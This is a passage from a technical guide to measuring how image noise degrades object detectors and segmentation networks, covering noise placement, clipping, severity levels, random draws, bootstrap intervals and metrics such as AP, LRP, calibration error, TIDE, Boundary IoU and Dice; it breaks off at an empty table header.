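Noise can validly be added before or after resizing, but the two tests measure different things. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) blurred microscope images before resizing to represent poor focus in the optics, and after resizing to represent digital damage to the model's input. It adjusted the blur strength for the difference in resolution so that the two results were comparable. The same correction for noise would be to add σ = 30 at 1280 pixels when the aim is σ = 15 at 640. Sensor noise arises at full resolution, so a test of a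 complete camera system should add noise before resizing. Adding it afterwards gives more control when testing the network alone.

### Clipping and rounding

The most widely used noise levels come from ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs for testing classifiers, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The Python package yamle includes an adapted copy of their code, which sets σ to 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 for ordinary photographs. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) lists the same five values and reports that newly generated noise at these levels matched the ImageNet-C images.

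After adding the noise, the code sets every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1. This clipping reduces the standard deviation of the noise below σ. The last column of the table gives the average PSNR that *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports for COCO images.

| Level | σ (0 to 1) | σ (0 to 255) | PSNR without clipping | PSNR measured on COCO |
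|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20.4 | 21.9 dB | 22.3 dB |
| 2 | 0.12 | 30.6 | 18.4 dB | 19.0 dB |
| 3 | 0.18 | 45.9 | 14.9 dB | 15.8 dB |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66.3 | 11.7 dB | 13.1 dB |
| 5 | 0.38 | 96.9 | 8.4 dB | 10.6 dB |

The gap grows from 0.4 dB to 2.2 dB, and clipping is enough to explain it. At level 5, clipping affects about 19% of mid-grey pixels and half of black ones. A mid-grey image would have a PSNR of 10.0 dB and a black one 11.5 dB, so 10.6 dB is a plausible average for photographs.

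Clipping also stops the noise from averaging to zero. A black pixel can only become brighter, and at level 5 the average black pixel has a brightness of 0.15. White pixels darken by the same amount. Strong noise therefore reduces contrast as well as adding grain, and some of the detector's loss of accuracy may come from the lower contrast. This affects dark images more than evenly lit ones, so the same σ can have different effects on two datasets.

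Rounding matters only at the weak end of a sweep. The package that Michaelis and colleagues published and its wrapper in imgaug, an image augmentation library, both convert their output to 8-bit integers by dropping the decimals. At σ = 20 steps, the only effect is an average darkening of half a step. But with extremely weak noise, about half of the pixels get slightly negative noise and lose a whole step. The PSNR then levels off near 51 dB, however small σ becomes. Rounding to the nearest integer avoids this.

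### Why level numbers are not a unit

Many papers report only a severity level from 1 to 5, but the same level can mean different amounts of noise, even within one piece of code. In the yamle code, level 5 sets σ to 0.10 for images of 32 by 32 pixels and to 0.18 for images of 64 by 64 pixels. For large photographs, a σ of 0.10 lies between levels 1 and 2.

Becker and colleagues measured how far such numbers diverge. Their benchmark, COCO-Degradation, applies 59 kinds of degradation to all 5,000 images of COCO's 2017 validation set, one at a time and at five levels each. It combines three families:

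- 19 corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C, which researchers designed as stress tests for models;
- 24 distortions from research on image quality, with levels chosen to look distinct to people;
- 16 simulated failures of cameras and their electronics, such as sensor damage and faulty white balance.

Becker and colleagues left the original levels as they were and measured the strength of each in three ways. PSNR compares pixel values. SSIM, or structural similarity, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and they report it as 1 − SSIM so that higher values mean more damage. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes from the clean and the degraded image, and it also rises with damage. The two families with plain random noise give these results:

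| Level | "Gaussian Noise" PSNR | "Gaussian Noise" 1 − SSIM | "Gaussian Noise" LPIPS | "White Noise" PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3 dB | 0.010 | 0.329 | 30.2 dB |
| 2 | 19.0 dB | 0.017 | 0.419 | 27.3 dB |
| 3 | 15.8 dB | 0.027 | 0.513 | 25.5 dB |
| 4 | 13.1 dB | 0.042 | 0.595 | 23.4 dB |
| 5 | 10.6 dB | 0.067 | 0.664 | 20.5 dB |

"Gaussian Noise" belongs to the ImageNet-C family and "White Noise" to the image-quality family. At level 3 they differ by almost 10 dB, so typical pixel errors are three times as large in the ImageNet-C version. The strongest "White Noise" falls between the first and second levels of "Gaussian Noise". Ignoring clipping, the "White Noise" levels correspond to σ of about 8 to 24 on the 0 to 255 scale, close to the range that Makarichev and colleagues considered realistic. One paper may therefore correctly report a small loss at level 5 of "White Noise" while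 another correctly reports a collapse at level 5 of "Gaussian Noise" for the same detector.

The detector results followed the same pattern. Becker and colleagues ran YOLOv10-m on every set and found that ImageNet-C corruptions generally reduced accuracy more than image-quality distortions with the same level number. They repeated the test with YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR to see whether the trends depended on the architecture.

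Measuring the images also exposes faults in the software. In the image-quality family, "Impulse Noise" has a PSNR of 50 dB at all five levels, which Becker and colleagues associate with practically unchanged images. "JPEG" at level 5 has a PSNR of 0.5 dB, as if compression had swapped black and white almost everywhere. Neither figure is plausible for the named operation, and an error in converting the pixel scale seems a likely cause. Without the PSNR measurements, a detector tested on these images would appear perfectly robust to impulse noise.

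The SSIM figures in the table also deserve caution. With the usual constants, level 5 noise on a patch whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.1 before noise is added should give a 1 − SSIM of roughly 0.8, far above the reported 0.067. The PSNR figures agree well with the known values of σ, so they are the safer guide.

PSNR works well for comparing levels of Gaussian noise but poorly for comparing different kinds of corruption. Michaelis and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN tended to keep slightly more of its accuracy under corruptions that changed the pixels more, with a correlation of 0.45. Fog changes brightness everywhere but leaves local patterns intact, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels but greatly reduces accuracy. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) reports that level 5 Gaussian noise, measured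 as a distance between images, was 69% larger in ImageNet-C than in the paper's own benchmark, yet classifiers lost more accuracy overall on the paper's benchmark.

### Spacing the levels

The lowest ImageNet-C noise level is about σ = 20 on the 0 to 255 scale, so a curve drawn from clean images to that level skips most of the noise that a working camera is likely to produce. A detector that loses accuracy steadily from σ = 5 and one that keeps its accuracy until σ = 18 could look identical on this curve.

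Multiplying σ by a constant factor at each level gives equal steps in decibels if no pixel values are clipped. Equal steps in σ are not ideal, because going from 5 to 10 doubles the noise, while going from 75 to 80 is hardly visible. ImageNet-C comes close to constant decibel steps by multiplying σ by about 1.5 per level, but clipping reduces the measured step from 3.3 dB at the weak end to 2.5 dB at the strong end.

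*Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations*, a tutorial for the robustness-testing toolkit NRTK, shows how evenly spaced test values can waste runs. The tester sets a lowest value, a highest value and a count, and the program spaces the values evenly. The tutorial's "noise" sweep varies the number of bits per pixel, from 1 to 16. On its single test image, mAP stays at 1 from about 10 bits upward, so nearly half of the 16 runs fall on the flat part of the curve.

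The sweep should increase the noise until the detector finds almost nothing. Becker and colleagues observe that some models stay fairly stable over the five standard levels of a degradation and then fail sharply beyond them, which a sweep that stops too early would miss. But very strong noise also hides the object from people, so *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering image models, excludes level 5 of ImageNet-C. The strongest levels are useful for finding where a model fails, but they can distort any score averaged over the sweep.

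If computing time is limited, the tester can run a coarse sweep first, then add noise levels where the curve is steepest. Choosing the extra levels on separate images prevents the tester from placing them where a favoured model happens to do well. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* used 40 values of σ from 0.01 to 0.60, but it compared images without running a detector on each set.

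### Random draws

Noise is random, so a low-confidence box may appear in one noisy copy of an image and not in another. If a test set contains 1,000 objects and the detector finds each one independently with a probability of one half at some σ, recall varies between noise draws with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over five draws per image reduces this to 0.7 points. *SwordBench* uses five random seeds for Gaussian noise. With thousands of images, one draw may be enough for the overall AP, but rare classes and individual images need more.

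All models should receive the same noise draws. Otherwise one detector may be tested on slightly easier images than another. The imgaug functions accept a seed, the number that starts the random generator, with every call. Deriving the seed from the image's name and the draw number gives each image the same noise regardless of processing order.

Reusing the same noise pattern across noise levels also helps. The tester draws one array z of standard normal numbers for each image x and computes x + σz for every σ, so only the strength of the noise changes. The resulting curve is smoother, because chance differences between patterns no longer add to the differences between neighbouring levels. However, an unrepresentative pattern then affects the whole curve, which is another reason to repeat the sweep with several patterns.

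Using the same noise draws for every model is simple if you add the noise before resizing. If you add it afterwards, models with different input sizes need noise arrays of different shapes, so their noise can't be identical.

Saving the noisy images is the surest way to give everyone the same test. The instructions for ImageNet-C, copied on ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend using its saved JPEG files rather than computing the noise afresh, so that results are consistent. But JPEG compression alters the noise, and Ford and colleagues found that this can greatly change a classifier's accuracy. A lossless format such as PNG gives the same repeatability without compression altering the noise. ImageNet-S stores plain arrays of pixel values instead of JPEG files.

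### Detector settings

Becker and colleagues give all their detectors a 640-pixel input and keep every box with a confidence of at least 0.001. At this threshold, a box that loses confidence moves down the ranking instead of dropping out of the precision-recall curve. A product with a fixed threshold needs a separate test at that threshold, which its developer should choose on clean images before the sweep.

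Noise can split one confident box into several weaker ones, and the overlap threshold for non-maximum suppression determines how many remain. Models that use non-maximum suppression should therefore share one threshold. Some models, such as RT-DETR, don't use it, so comparisons that include them test each detector together with its usual filtering. The limit on boxes per image, often 100, should also be the same for every model, because noise may produce many false boxes.

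Testing every network at the same input size isn't always fair. A network trained at 1280 pixels may do badly at 640 even on clean images, and a larger input preserves more detail in small objects. A comparison of architectures should use one input size and models trained at that size. If the aim is to compare finished products, each can use its own size, provided that the noise is added to the original photograph before resizing and the results are not attributed to architecture alone.

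Measuring accuracy requires scoring detections against human labels at every noise level, including zero. The NRTK tutorial instead uses the detector's own output on the clean image as ground truth, so mAP starts at 1.0 by construction. This needs no labels and is a handy check that the program works, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a person in the clean image, it loses points when noise removes the mistake.

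### Noise in the training data

A model trained on Gaussian noise has an advantage in a Gaussian noise test. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that fitting a model to the test corruptions leads researchers to overestimate its robustness. They supply other corruptions for tuning, and Michaelis and colleagues adopt four of them: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Speckle noise resembles Gaussian noise but grows with pixel brightness. Tuning on it follows the benchmark's rules, but it still gives the model some exposure to noise before the test.

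Training a detector on noisy images is legitimate, but the paper should state the range of σ, its scale and the share of noisy images, and put noise-trained models in a separate group. It must also describe the backbone's earlier training on classification. When Michaelis and colleagues added images repainted in the style of artworks to that stage alone, a detector's average score on corrupted PASCAL VOC images rose from 45.7 to 50.6.

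### How many images, and how certain the result is

A fair sweep uses the same images at every noise level. Becker and colleagues describe an alternative in which each image receives only one corruption at one level. That saves computing time, but a difference between two noise levels then also reflects a difference between two sets of photographs. Using fewer images at the strong levels would also save time, but it would skew the comparison because AP tends to be lower on larger test sets. For this reason, Michaelis and colleagues used exactly 725 images for each weather condition in one of their experiments.

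The bootstrap estimates how much a score depends on which images are in the test set. From a test set of N images, the program draws N at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It computes AP on this sample, then repeats both steps a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form a 95% confidence interval. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) used this method for detection AP, following PASCAL VOC.

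In a noise sweep, the unit to resample is the original photograph. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on matching images with text, draws each photograph together with all its corrupted versions and computes differences between conditions within each of 5,000 resamples. *Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation* (2026) adds that repeated copies of a photograph need separate identifiers, or the scoring program will merge them.

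Pairing can make the interval much narrower, because a photograph that is hard for one detector is usually hard for another. If two AP scores each have a standard error of 1 point and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard error of 0.45 points. Treating the scores as independent would give 1.41 points.

The *Auditing* paper also uses a contrast that suits noise sweeps well. For detectors A and B, it becomes

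[AP(A, σ) − AP(B, σ)] − [AP(A, 0) − AP(B, 0)].

If A's AP falls from 50 to 35 under noise and B's falls from 45 to 33, A's lead shrinks from 5 points to 2. The contrast is 2 − 5 = −3, so A loses three points more than B. If the interval for the contrast excludes zero, the detectors differ in how much AP they lose. Their ranking can still stay the same, as it does here, with A ahead of B.

The simple percentile interval can be slightly too optimistic. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared it with the BCa bootstrap, which corrects for bias and skew. BCa intervals contained the true value more often for the mean of every segmentation measure tested and for average precision in classification. The comparison did not include detection AP, but BCa is a sensible choice where the software offers it.

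These intervals all apply only to the trained models tested. A model from another training run of the same design might respond differently to noise, so a claim that one *architecture* is more robust requires several runs of each. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) pairs runs of two methods and estimates the probability that one beats the other, with a bootstrap interval over the pairs.

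### A protocol

A tester with a set of labelled photographs and several trained detectors could proceed as follows.

1. Decide whether the noise represents a camera or a controlled disturbance of the network's input, and place it before or after resizing accordingly.
2. Start with σ = 0, 5, 7, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 56 and 80 on the 0 to 255 scale, which gives steps of about 3 dB above zero. Use a pilot on other images to add levels where accuracy falls fastest, and continue upwards if the detectors still work at 80.
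3. Draw five noise arrays per photograph from recorded seeds. Multiply each by every σ, add it to the photograph, clip, round to the nearest integer and save the result without loss.
4. Measure the PSNR of the images that reach the network, against clean images resized in the same way. It should fall at every step.
5. Run all models on the same files with fixed settings, and check that σ = 0 reproduces each model's known clean score.
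6. Score every level against the human labels, and compute paired bootstrap intervals over photographs, keeping all noisy versions of a photograph together.

For any degradation test, Becker and colleagues recommend reporting the software, its severity schedule, its place in their taxonomy, the selection of images and the measures of strength. Repeating a Gaussian noise sweep takes a few more facts:

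| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise | independent for each pixel and channel; every σ, on the 0 to 255 scale |
| Position and resizing | added at 1280 pixels, then area averaging to 640; library and version |
| Clipping and storage | clipped to 0–255, rounded to the nearest integer, saved as PNG |
| Measured strength | mean PSNR at the network input for every σ |
| Random draws | five per photograph, the same for all models; seeds and code |
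| Model | exact weights, input size, confidence threshold, overlap threshold, maximum number of boxes |
| Training | no pixel noise at any stage, or its σ range and the share of noisy images |
| Images and score | all 5,000 COCO validation images; AP averaged over IoU 0.50 to 0.95 |
| Uncertainty | paired bootstrap over photographs, 5,000 resamples; number of training runs |

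## How to measure the loss of accuracy

A noise sweep produces a curve with one score for each noise level. P(σ) is the score at noise level σ, usually AP for a detector, and P(0) is the score on clean images. The full curve is the most informative result, but comparing many models requires a shorter summary, and different summaries can rank the same models differently.

### Summaries of the curve

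The simplest summaries compare one noise level with the clean images:

absolute loss = P(0) − P(σ)

relative score = P(σ) / P(0)

The normalised area under the curve covers the whole sweep, up to the strongest noise σ_max:

area = (1 / (σ_max · P(0))) · ∫ P(σ) dσ, taken from 0 to σ_max

It equals 1 for a detector that loses nothing. The half-AP noise level is the σ at which P(σ) = P(0)/2. Suppose a sweep gives these results:

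| σ (0 to 255) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 40 | 38 | 32 | 18 | 4 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.53 and a half-AP noise level of about 37. If the tester stops at σ = 40, the area rises to 0.78, while the half-AP level stays at 37. An area therefore can't be interpreted without the range of noise levels it covers. The half-AP level doesn't depend on that range as long as the sweep reaches it, but two detectors can share the same half-AP level even if one has already lost a quarter of its AP at σ = 10.

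Benchmarks with several kinds of corruption also average over the kinds. Michaelis and colleagues define mean performance under corruption and its relative version as

mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P(0)

where P(c, s) is the score under corruption c at severity level s. With N_c = 15 corruptions and N_s = 5 levels, mPC is the mean of 75 scores, and only five of them involve Gaussian noise. If a detector's AP under Gaussian noise fell by 15 points at every level, its mPC would fall by just one point. A test of Gaussian noise alone can use the same formulas with N_c = 1, but the result is not comparable with a 15-corruption mPC.

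### Why absolute and relative scores disagree

Some COCO results from Michaelis and colleagues, covering all 15 corruptions, show how far the summaries can diverge. Cascade R-CNN refines its boxes in several stages, and Hybrid Task Cascade combines a similar design with a stronger backbone and more training data.

| Model | Clean AP | mPC | Absolute loss | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
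| Cascade R-CNN | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 50% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN trained only on repainted images | 21.5 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 66% |

Faster R-CNN and Hybrid Task Cascade lose almost the same number of points, but the loss is a smaller share of Hybrid Task Cascade's higher clean score. If corruption lowered every model's AP by exactly 18 points, rPC would be 1 − 18/P(0), which is 50% for a clean AP of 36.3 and 64% for 50.6. The difference in clean AP could therefore explain nearly the whole gap in rPC. Cascade R-CNN, by contrast, loses two points more than Faster R-CNN but keeps the same share of its clean score.

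The last row shows why a detector should not be chosen by its loss of accuracy. The model trained only on images repainted in the style of artworks has the smallest absolute loss and the highest rPC in the table, but it is the least accurate of the four even on corrupted images. Michaelis and colleagues rank models by mPC and ask developers to report clean AP and rPC as well.

| Question | Score |
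|---|---|
| Which detector is most accurate in this noise? | P(σ), or mPC for a set of corruptions |
| How many points does the noise cost? | P(0) − P(σ) |
| What share of its clean score does the detector keep? | P(σ)/P(0), or rPC |
| How much does it keep on average up to a given noise level? | normalised area |
| How much noise halves its AP? | half-AP noise level |

None of these scores measures the share of objects found. A detector whose AP falls to half its clean value may still find far more than half of the objects it found before, because AP also falls when boxes are poorly placed or false detections increase.

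### Misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold

AP summarizes a detector's ranking of boxes over all confidence thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. Suppose a product shows only boxes with confidence of at least 0.50. If noise multiplies every confidence by 0.7, box 3 in the earlier picture of three cars drops from 0.60 to 0.42 and disappears, so recall falls from 2/3 to 1/3 while AP stays at 0.56.

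AP doesn't help in choosing the threshold either. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) found that every detector it compared had its highest AP with no threshold. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) reports that one detector, ATSS, returned an average of 86 boxes per COCO image, although the images average only 7.3 labelled objects.

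Both papers use the Localisation-Recall-Precision error, or LRP, instead. It counts false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true positives (TP) above the threshold, and adds a penalty for each true positive whose box fits badly:

LRP = [FP + FN + Σ (1 − IoU)/(1 − τ)] / (FP + FN + TP)

The sum runs over the true positives, and τ is the IoU needed for a match. In the car example with τ = 0.50, LRP rises from 0.73 to 0.79 when box 3 disappears. A very low confidence threshold raises LRP by adding false positives, and a very high one raises it by adding misses, so the threshold with the lowest LRP is a reasonable compromise. Oksuz and colleagues found that this threshold was about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, which left about six boxes per image for both. Testing every model at the same threshold would therefore put some at a disadvantage even without noise.

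Sweeping σ with each model's threshold fixed at its clean-image value gives two curves, recall and false alarms per image. Another useful test is lowering the threshold at each σ until recall returns to its clean value, then counting the false alarms that result. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, did this for darkness and bad weather. They set YOLOv8x's threshold on clear days so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. At the same threshold, it missed 28–36% at night. Lowering the threshold to bring misses back to 20% resulted in 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for all but a few products. Night images differ from day images in much more than noise, so these figures don't predict the effect of any particular σ, but the same method can be applied directly to noise.

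### Whether confidence still means the same thing

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* introduced the usual measure, the detection expected calibration error, or D-ECE (2020). In its basic form, the program sorts boxes into bins by confidence and computes

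D-ECE = Σ_j (n_j/n) · |mean confidence in bin j − precision in bin j|

where n_j of the n boxes fall into bin j. If 78 of 100 boxes with an average confidence of 0.80 are correct on clean images, that bin's gap is 0.02. If noise reduces the number to 55 without lowering the confidence, the gap becomes 0.25, and any later software that relies on the confidence will trust the detector too much. The localisation-aware version by Oksuz and colleagues, LaECE, compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. If the 55 boxes have an average IoU of 0.8, the target is 0.44 and the gap grows to 0.36.

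A detector's calibration can stay almost constant while its accuracy falls sharply. Kuzucu and colleagues tested Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, with a variant of LaECE that compares confidence directly with IoU. On COCO, image corruptions raised the calibration error only from 12.7 to 14.6, but raised the LRP error from 57.3 to 71.5. On Cityscapes street scenes, the calibration error rose from 20.3 to 21.4 and the LRP error from 57.2 to 80.2. The results under corruption are averages over Gaussian noise and many other corruptions.

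*A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) points out that neither D-ECE nor LaECE counts missed objects. A detector that reports one car with complete certainty and misses nine others can therefore have perfect calibration. Similarly, *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) found that choosing a confidence threshold by D-ECE pushes it towards 1.0 and discards almost every box.

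Adding useless boxes can also improve a detector's calibration score. When Oksuz and colleagues added one-pixel boxes with zero confidence, LaECE improved while AP stayed the same. A calibration error measured under noise is therefore informative only when reported with the recall at the same threshold.

### Results by size and class

Averaging over all objects can hide the loss of accuracy that theory predicts for small ones. COCO's scoring software reports AP separately for objects with areas below 32² pixels, from 32² to 96², and above 96². A sweep over noise levels should plot AP for each group, using object sizes from the original photograph so that resizing does not move objects between groups.

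Averaging over classes can hide a severe failure in a class that matters. COCO has 80 classes, and mAP weights them equally. If noise lowered the AP for "person" by 40 points and left the other 79 classes unchanged, mAP would fall by only half a point. Per-class results should include the number of labelled objects in each class, because scores for rare classes are less certain.

### Missing objects or badly placed boxes

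Comparing the percentage loss in AP at an IoU of 0.50 with the loss in the COCO average from 0.50 to 0.95 gives a first indication of how noise harms detection. Suppose noise lowers AP at 0.50 from 60 to 54, a loss of 10%, and the COCO average from 40 to 30, a loss of 25%. Most boxes still overlap their objects enough to count at 0.50, but they fit less well. Similar percentage losses would suggest that the detector mainly misses objects or ranks correct boxes below false ones.

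This comparison can mislead if noise makes the detector miss small objects first. Moving a box sideways by two pixels lowers its IoU to 0.82 if the object is 20 pixels wide, but only to 0.98 if it is 200 pixels wide. Without the small objects, the remaining boxes may fit better on average even though noise has shifted every one of them. Comparing the IoU of the same objects with and without noise avoids this.

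Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, built a tool that separates the errors more fully. It assigns each one to one of six types and computes how much AP would rise if an imaginary helper fixed all errors of that type. With the usual IoU limits of 0.1 and 0.5, the types are:

| Error | What happened | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | box in the right place, wrong class | correct the class |
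| Localization | right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | move the box onto the object |
| Both | wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | delete the box |
| Duplicate | a higher-scoring box has already matched the object | delete the box |
| Background | IoU below 0.1 with every object | delete the box |
| Missed | no box that the first two fixes could turn into a match | leave the object out of the count |

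TIDE fixes each type of error separately, starting from the original results each time. COCO's analysis tool fixes the types one after another, which exaggerates whichever type comes last. Because TIDE's fixes are independent, the gains do not add up to the full gap between the original AP and 100. For the masks of one Mask R-CNN, AP at 0.50 was 58.1, removing all false positives added 15.9 points, and removing all misses added 17.8, for a total of 91.8.

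As noise increases, a growing "missed" gain means that the detector is missing more objects, and a growing "localization" gain points to badly placed boxes. These changes are not exact shares of the lost AP, because precision affects AP only over the range of recall that the detector reaches. Deleting false boxes therefore raises AP less when the detector finds few objects, so the "background" gain can shrink under strong noise even if false alarms increase. Counting false alarms at a fixed threshold reveals such an increase.

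COCO's average AP includes strict IoU thresholds such as 0.9, so it is far more sensitive to box position than AP at 0.50. When Bolya and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 for Mask R-CNN's boxes on clean COCO images, AP fell from 61.7 to 12.0, and the AP gained by correcting localization errors rose from 6.2 to 55.1.

A localization error can occur even when the part of the network that draws boxes works correctly. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) traced missed objects through detectors and found that TIDE's localization errors mostly came from the classification component. For example, a network may produce a well-placed box but give a worse one a higher score. TIDE describes the output, so finding the cause requires looking inside the network.

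### Following individual objects

AP and TIDE evaluate each run separately, so they can't show whether a detector finds the *same* objects with and without noise. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) matches each run's boxes to the true objects using the same rule as AP, then sorts the objects by whether they were found in both runs, only the first, only the second, or neither.

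Suppose 1,000 objects divide as follows:

| | Found in noisy image | Missed in noisy image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in clean image | 700 | 150 |
| Missed in clean image | 30 | 120 |

Recall falls from 85% to 73%, a loss of 12 points, but the result changed for 180 objects, or 18%. For each missed object, the method also checks whether a TIDE-style error would explain the miss. A tester can then list, for example, the cars that became localization errors when noise was added, and look at the images.

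Theodoridis and colleagues tested a Mask R-CNN with a FAN-S backbone, which is designed to be robust. They compared its detections on clean COCO images with those under Gaussian noise at level 3, where σ is 0.18, or about 46 brightness steps. The noise still impaired the detector considerably. However, the detector found some objects only after they added the noise, a result they describe as neither intuitive nor expected.

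A detector may find an object in the noisy image that it missed in the clean one because a random change moved a box past a cut-off. If the IoU cut-off is 0.5, a small shift can turn a miss at 0.49 into a match at 0.51. Noise can also raise a weak score enough for the box to enter the limited list that the scoring software accepts, or remove a competing box that had suppressed it. Repeating the test with new noise draws would help separate luck from a systematic effect. An object detected in one draw out of ten was probably near a cut-off, while one detected in all ten needs another explanation, such as noise covering a texture that had misled the network.

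The experiment covers one model at one noise level. The method also leaves out false positives that have no connection to a missed object, so a detector that covered the noisy image with boxes could look better than it is. Its object lists are most useful alongside AP and a count of false alarms. (Theodoridis and colleagues also use them to choose which detections to explain with attribution maps.)

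### Masks and their outlines

Box AP and mask AP fall by nearly the same proportion. In tests by Michaelis and colleagues, again averaged over 15 corruptions, Mask R-CNN kept 50.1% of its box AP and 49.1% of its mask AP on COCO, while Hybrid Task Cascade kept 64.7% and 64.0%. Mask AP is a poor test of outlines, so these results don't show that mask outlines survive about as well as boxes.

Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021), in *Boundary IoU*, explain why. When an object doubles in width and height, its area grows fourfold but its outline only doubles. An error of a few pixels along the edge therefore barely changes the mask IoU of a large object. Their alternative, Boundary IoU, compares only the parts of each mask that lie within a distance d of that mask's own outline:

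Boundary IoU = |G_b ∩ P_b| / |G_b ∪ P_b|

Here G_b is the inner border strip of the true mask, P_b is that of the predicted mask, and the vertical bars count pixels. In their experiments, d was 2% of the image diagonal, or 16 pixels for a 640 by 480 photograph. Suppose noise makes a network draw square masks that are four pixels too small on every side:

| True object | Mask IoU | Boundary IoU |
|---|---|---|
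| 200 × 200 pixels | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 40 × 40 pixels | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The large mask passes nine of COCO's ten IoU thresholds, so mask AP falls only slightly. Boundary IoU is the same for both objects. Cheng and colleagues also define Boundary AP, which adds Boundary IoU to the usual AP calculation. Boundary IoU is insensitive to errors far from both outlines, so it should be reported alongside mask AP rather than replace it. Even careful human labels do not reach 1 on either measure. Two annotations of the same refrigerator had a mask IoU of 0.97 and a Boundary IoU of 0.87.

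### When a score above zero means nothing

Many segmentation studies report the Dice score, which is twice the area that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the sum of their areas. Like IoU, it runs from 0 to 1. At extreme noise levels, a Dice score above zero may reflect only how the network failed, rather than any remaining ability to segment the image.

In *Defect Detection in Magnetic Systems Using U-Net and Statistical Measures*, Knapman, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,048 thin magnetic films, each with four small defects, and recorded 100 frames of the fluctuating magnetization. For every pixel they computed a summary over time, such as the mean or the standard deviation, and trained a U-Net to mark the defects on the resulting map. (A U-Net is a segmentation network that condenses an image into coarse features and then expands them to full resolution.) They added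 Gaussian noise to the frames before computing the maps, so computing the summaries transformed the noise before it reached the network.

The Dice score on clean data was about 0.89 with the time-averaged map of one magnetization component. Adding noise with a variance of 10⁻⁴ (σ = 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1) reduced it to about 0.05, but a network trained on equally noisy data still scored about 0.85. At variances of 10⁻² and above, even networks trained on noisy data mostly scored below about 0.1.

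At the strongest noise, several networks trained on clean data scored *higher* than their noise-trained counterparts. Knapman and colleagues looked at the masks and found that the clean-trained networks often labelled almost the whole image as defect, while the noise-trained ones more often labelled almost all of it as background. Both outputs are useless. But a mask that covers everything must overlap the true defects, and if these occupy a share a of the image, its Dice score is

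Dice = 2a / (1 + a).

With defects on 5% of the pixels, that is 0.095 for a network that has located nothing. An all-background mask scores zero.

Plotting the Dice score of an all-defect mask as a horizontal line on the graph makes it easy to recognize scores that come from labelling nearly every pixel as defect. Reporting the share of pixels that the network labels as defect at each σ also helps. For example, if the true share is 5% and the predicted share rises to 98%, the remaining Dice score is an artefact.

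## Results from image-corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark tests many models on the same set of image corruptions, each at fixed strengths. Gaussian noise is usually one of 15 or more corruptions, and many papers report only an average over all of them. Separate results for Gaussian noise exist mainly for segmentation networks. The averages are still useful for comparing many models, training methods and datasets under the same conditions.

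### How much accuracy models lose

Michaelis and colleagues brought this design from image classification to object detection. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the test images of three datasets and named the results PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. The noise group contains Gaussian noise, shot noise (which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor) and impulse noise (which sets scattered pixel values to black or white). The other groups are blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. A Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained separately for each dataset, had these scores:

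| Test images | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-C | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO-C | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes-C | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The clean scores on COCO and Cityscapes are almost equal, but the detector keeps a much smaller share of its score on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects. Resizing may also contribute, because their software enlarges a typical COCO photograph, which weakens pixel noise, but leaves Cityscapes images at their original height of 1,024 pixels. The 60% for PASCAL-C is not directly comparable with the other two figures because PASCAL scores use only the lenient IoU threshold of 0.50.

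Michaelis and colleagues plot the results for each corruption but tabulate only the averages. For semantic segmentation, Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, give separate figures for Gaussian noise. They tested the network DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes with five backbones. The scores are mean IoU in percent, averaged over severity levels:

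| Backbone | Clean | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|
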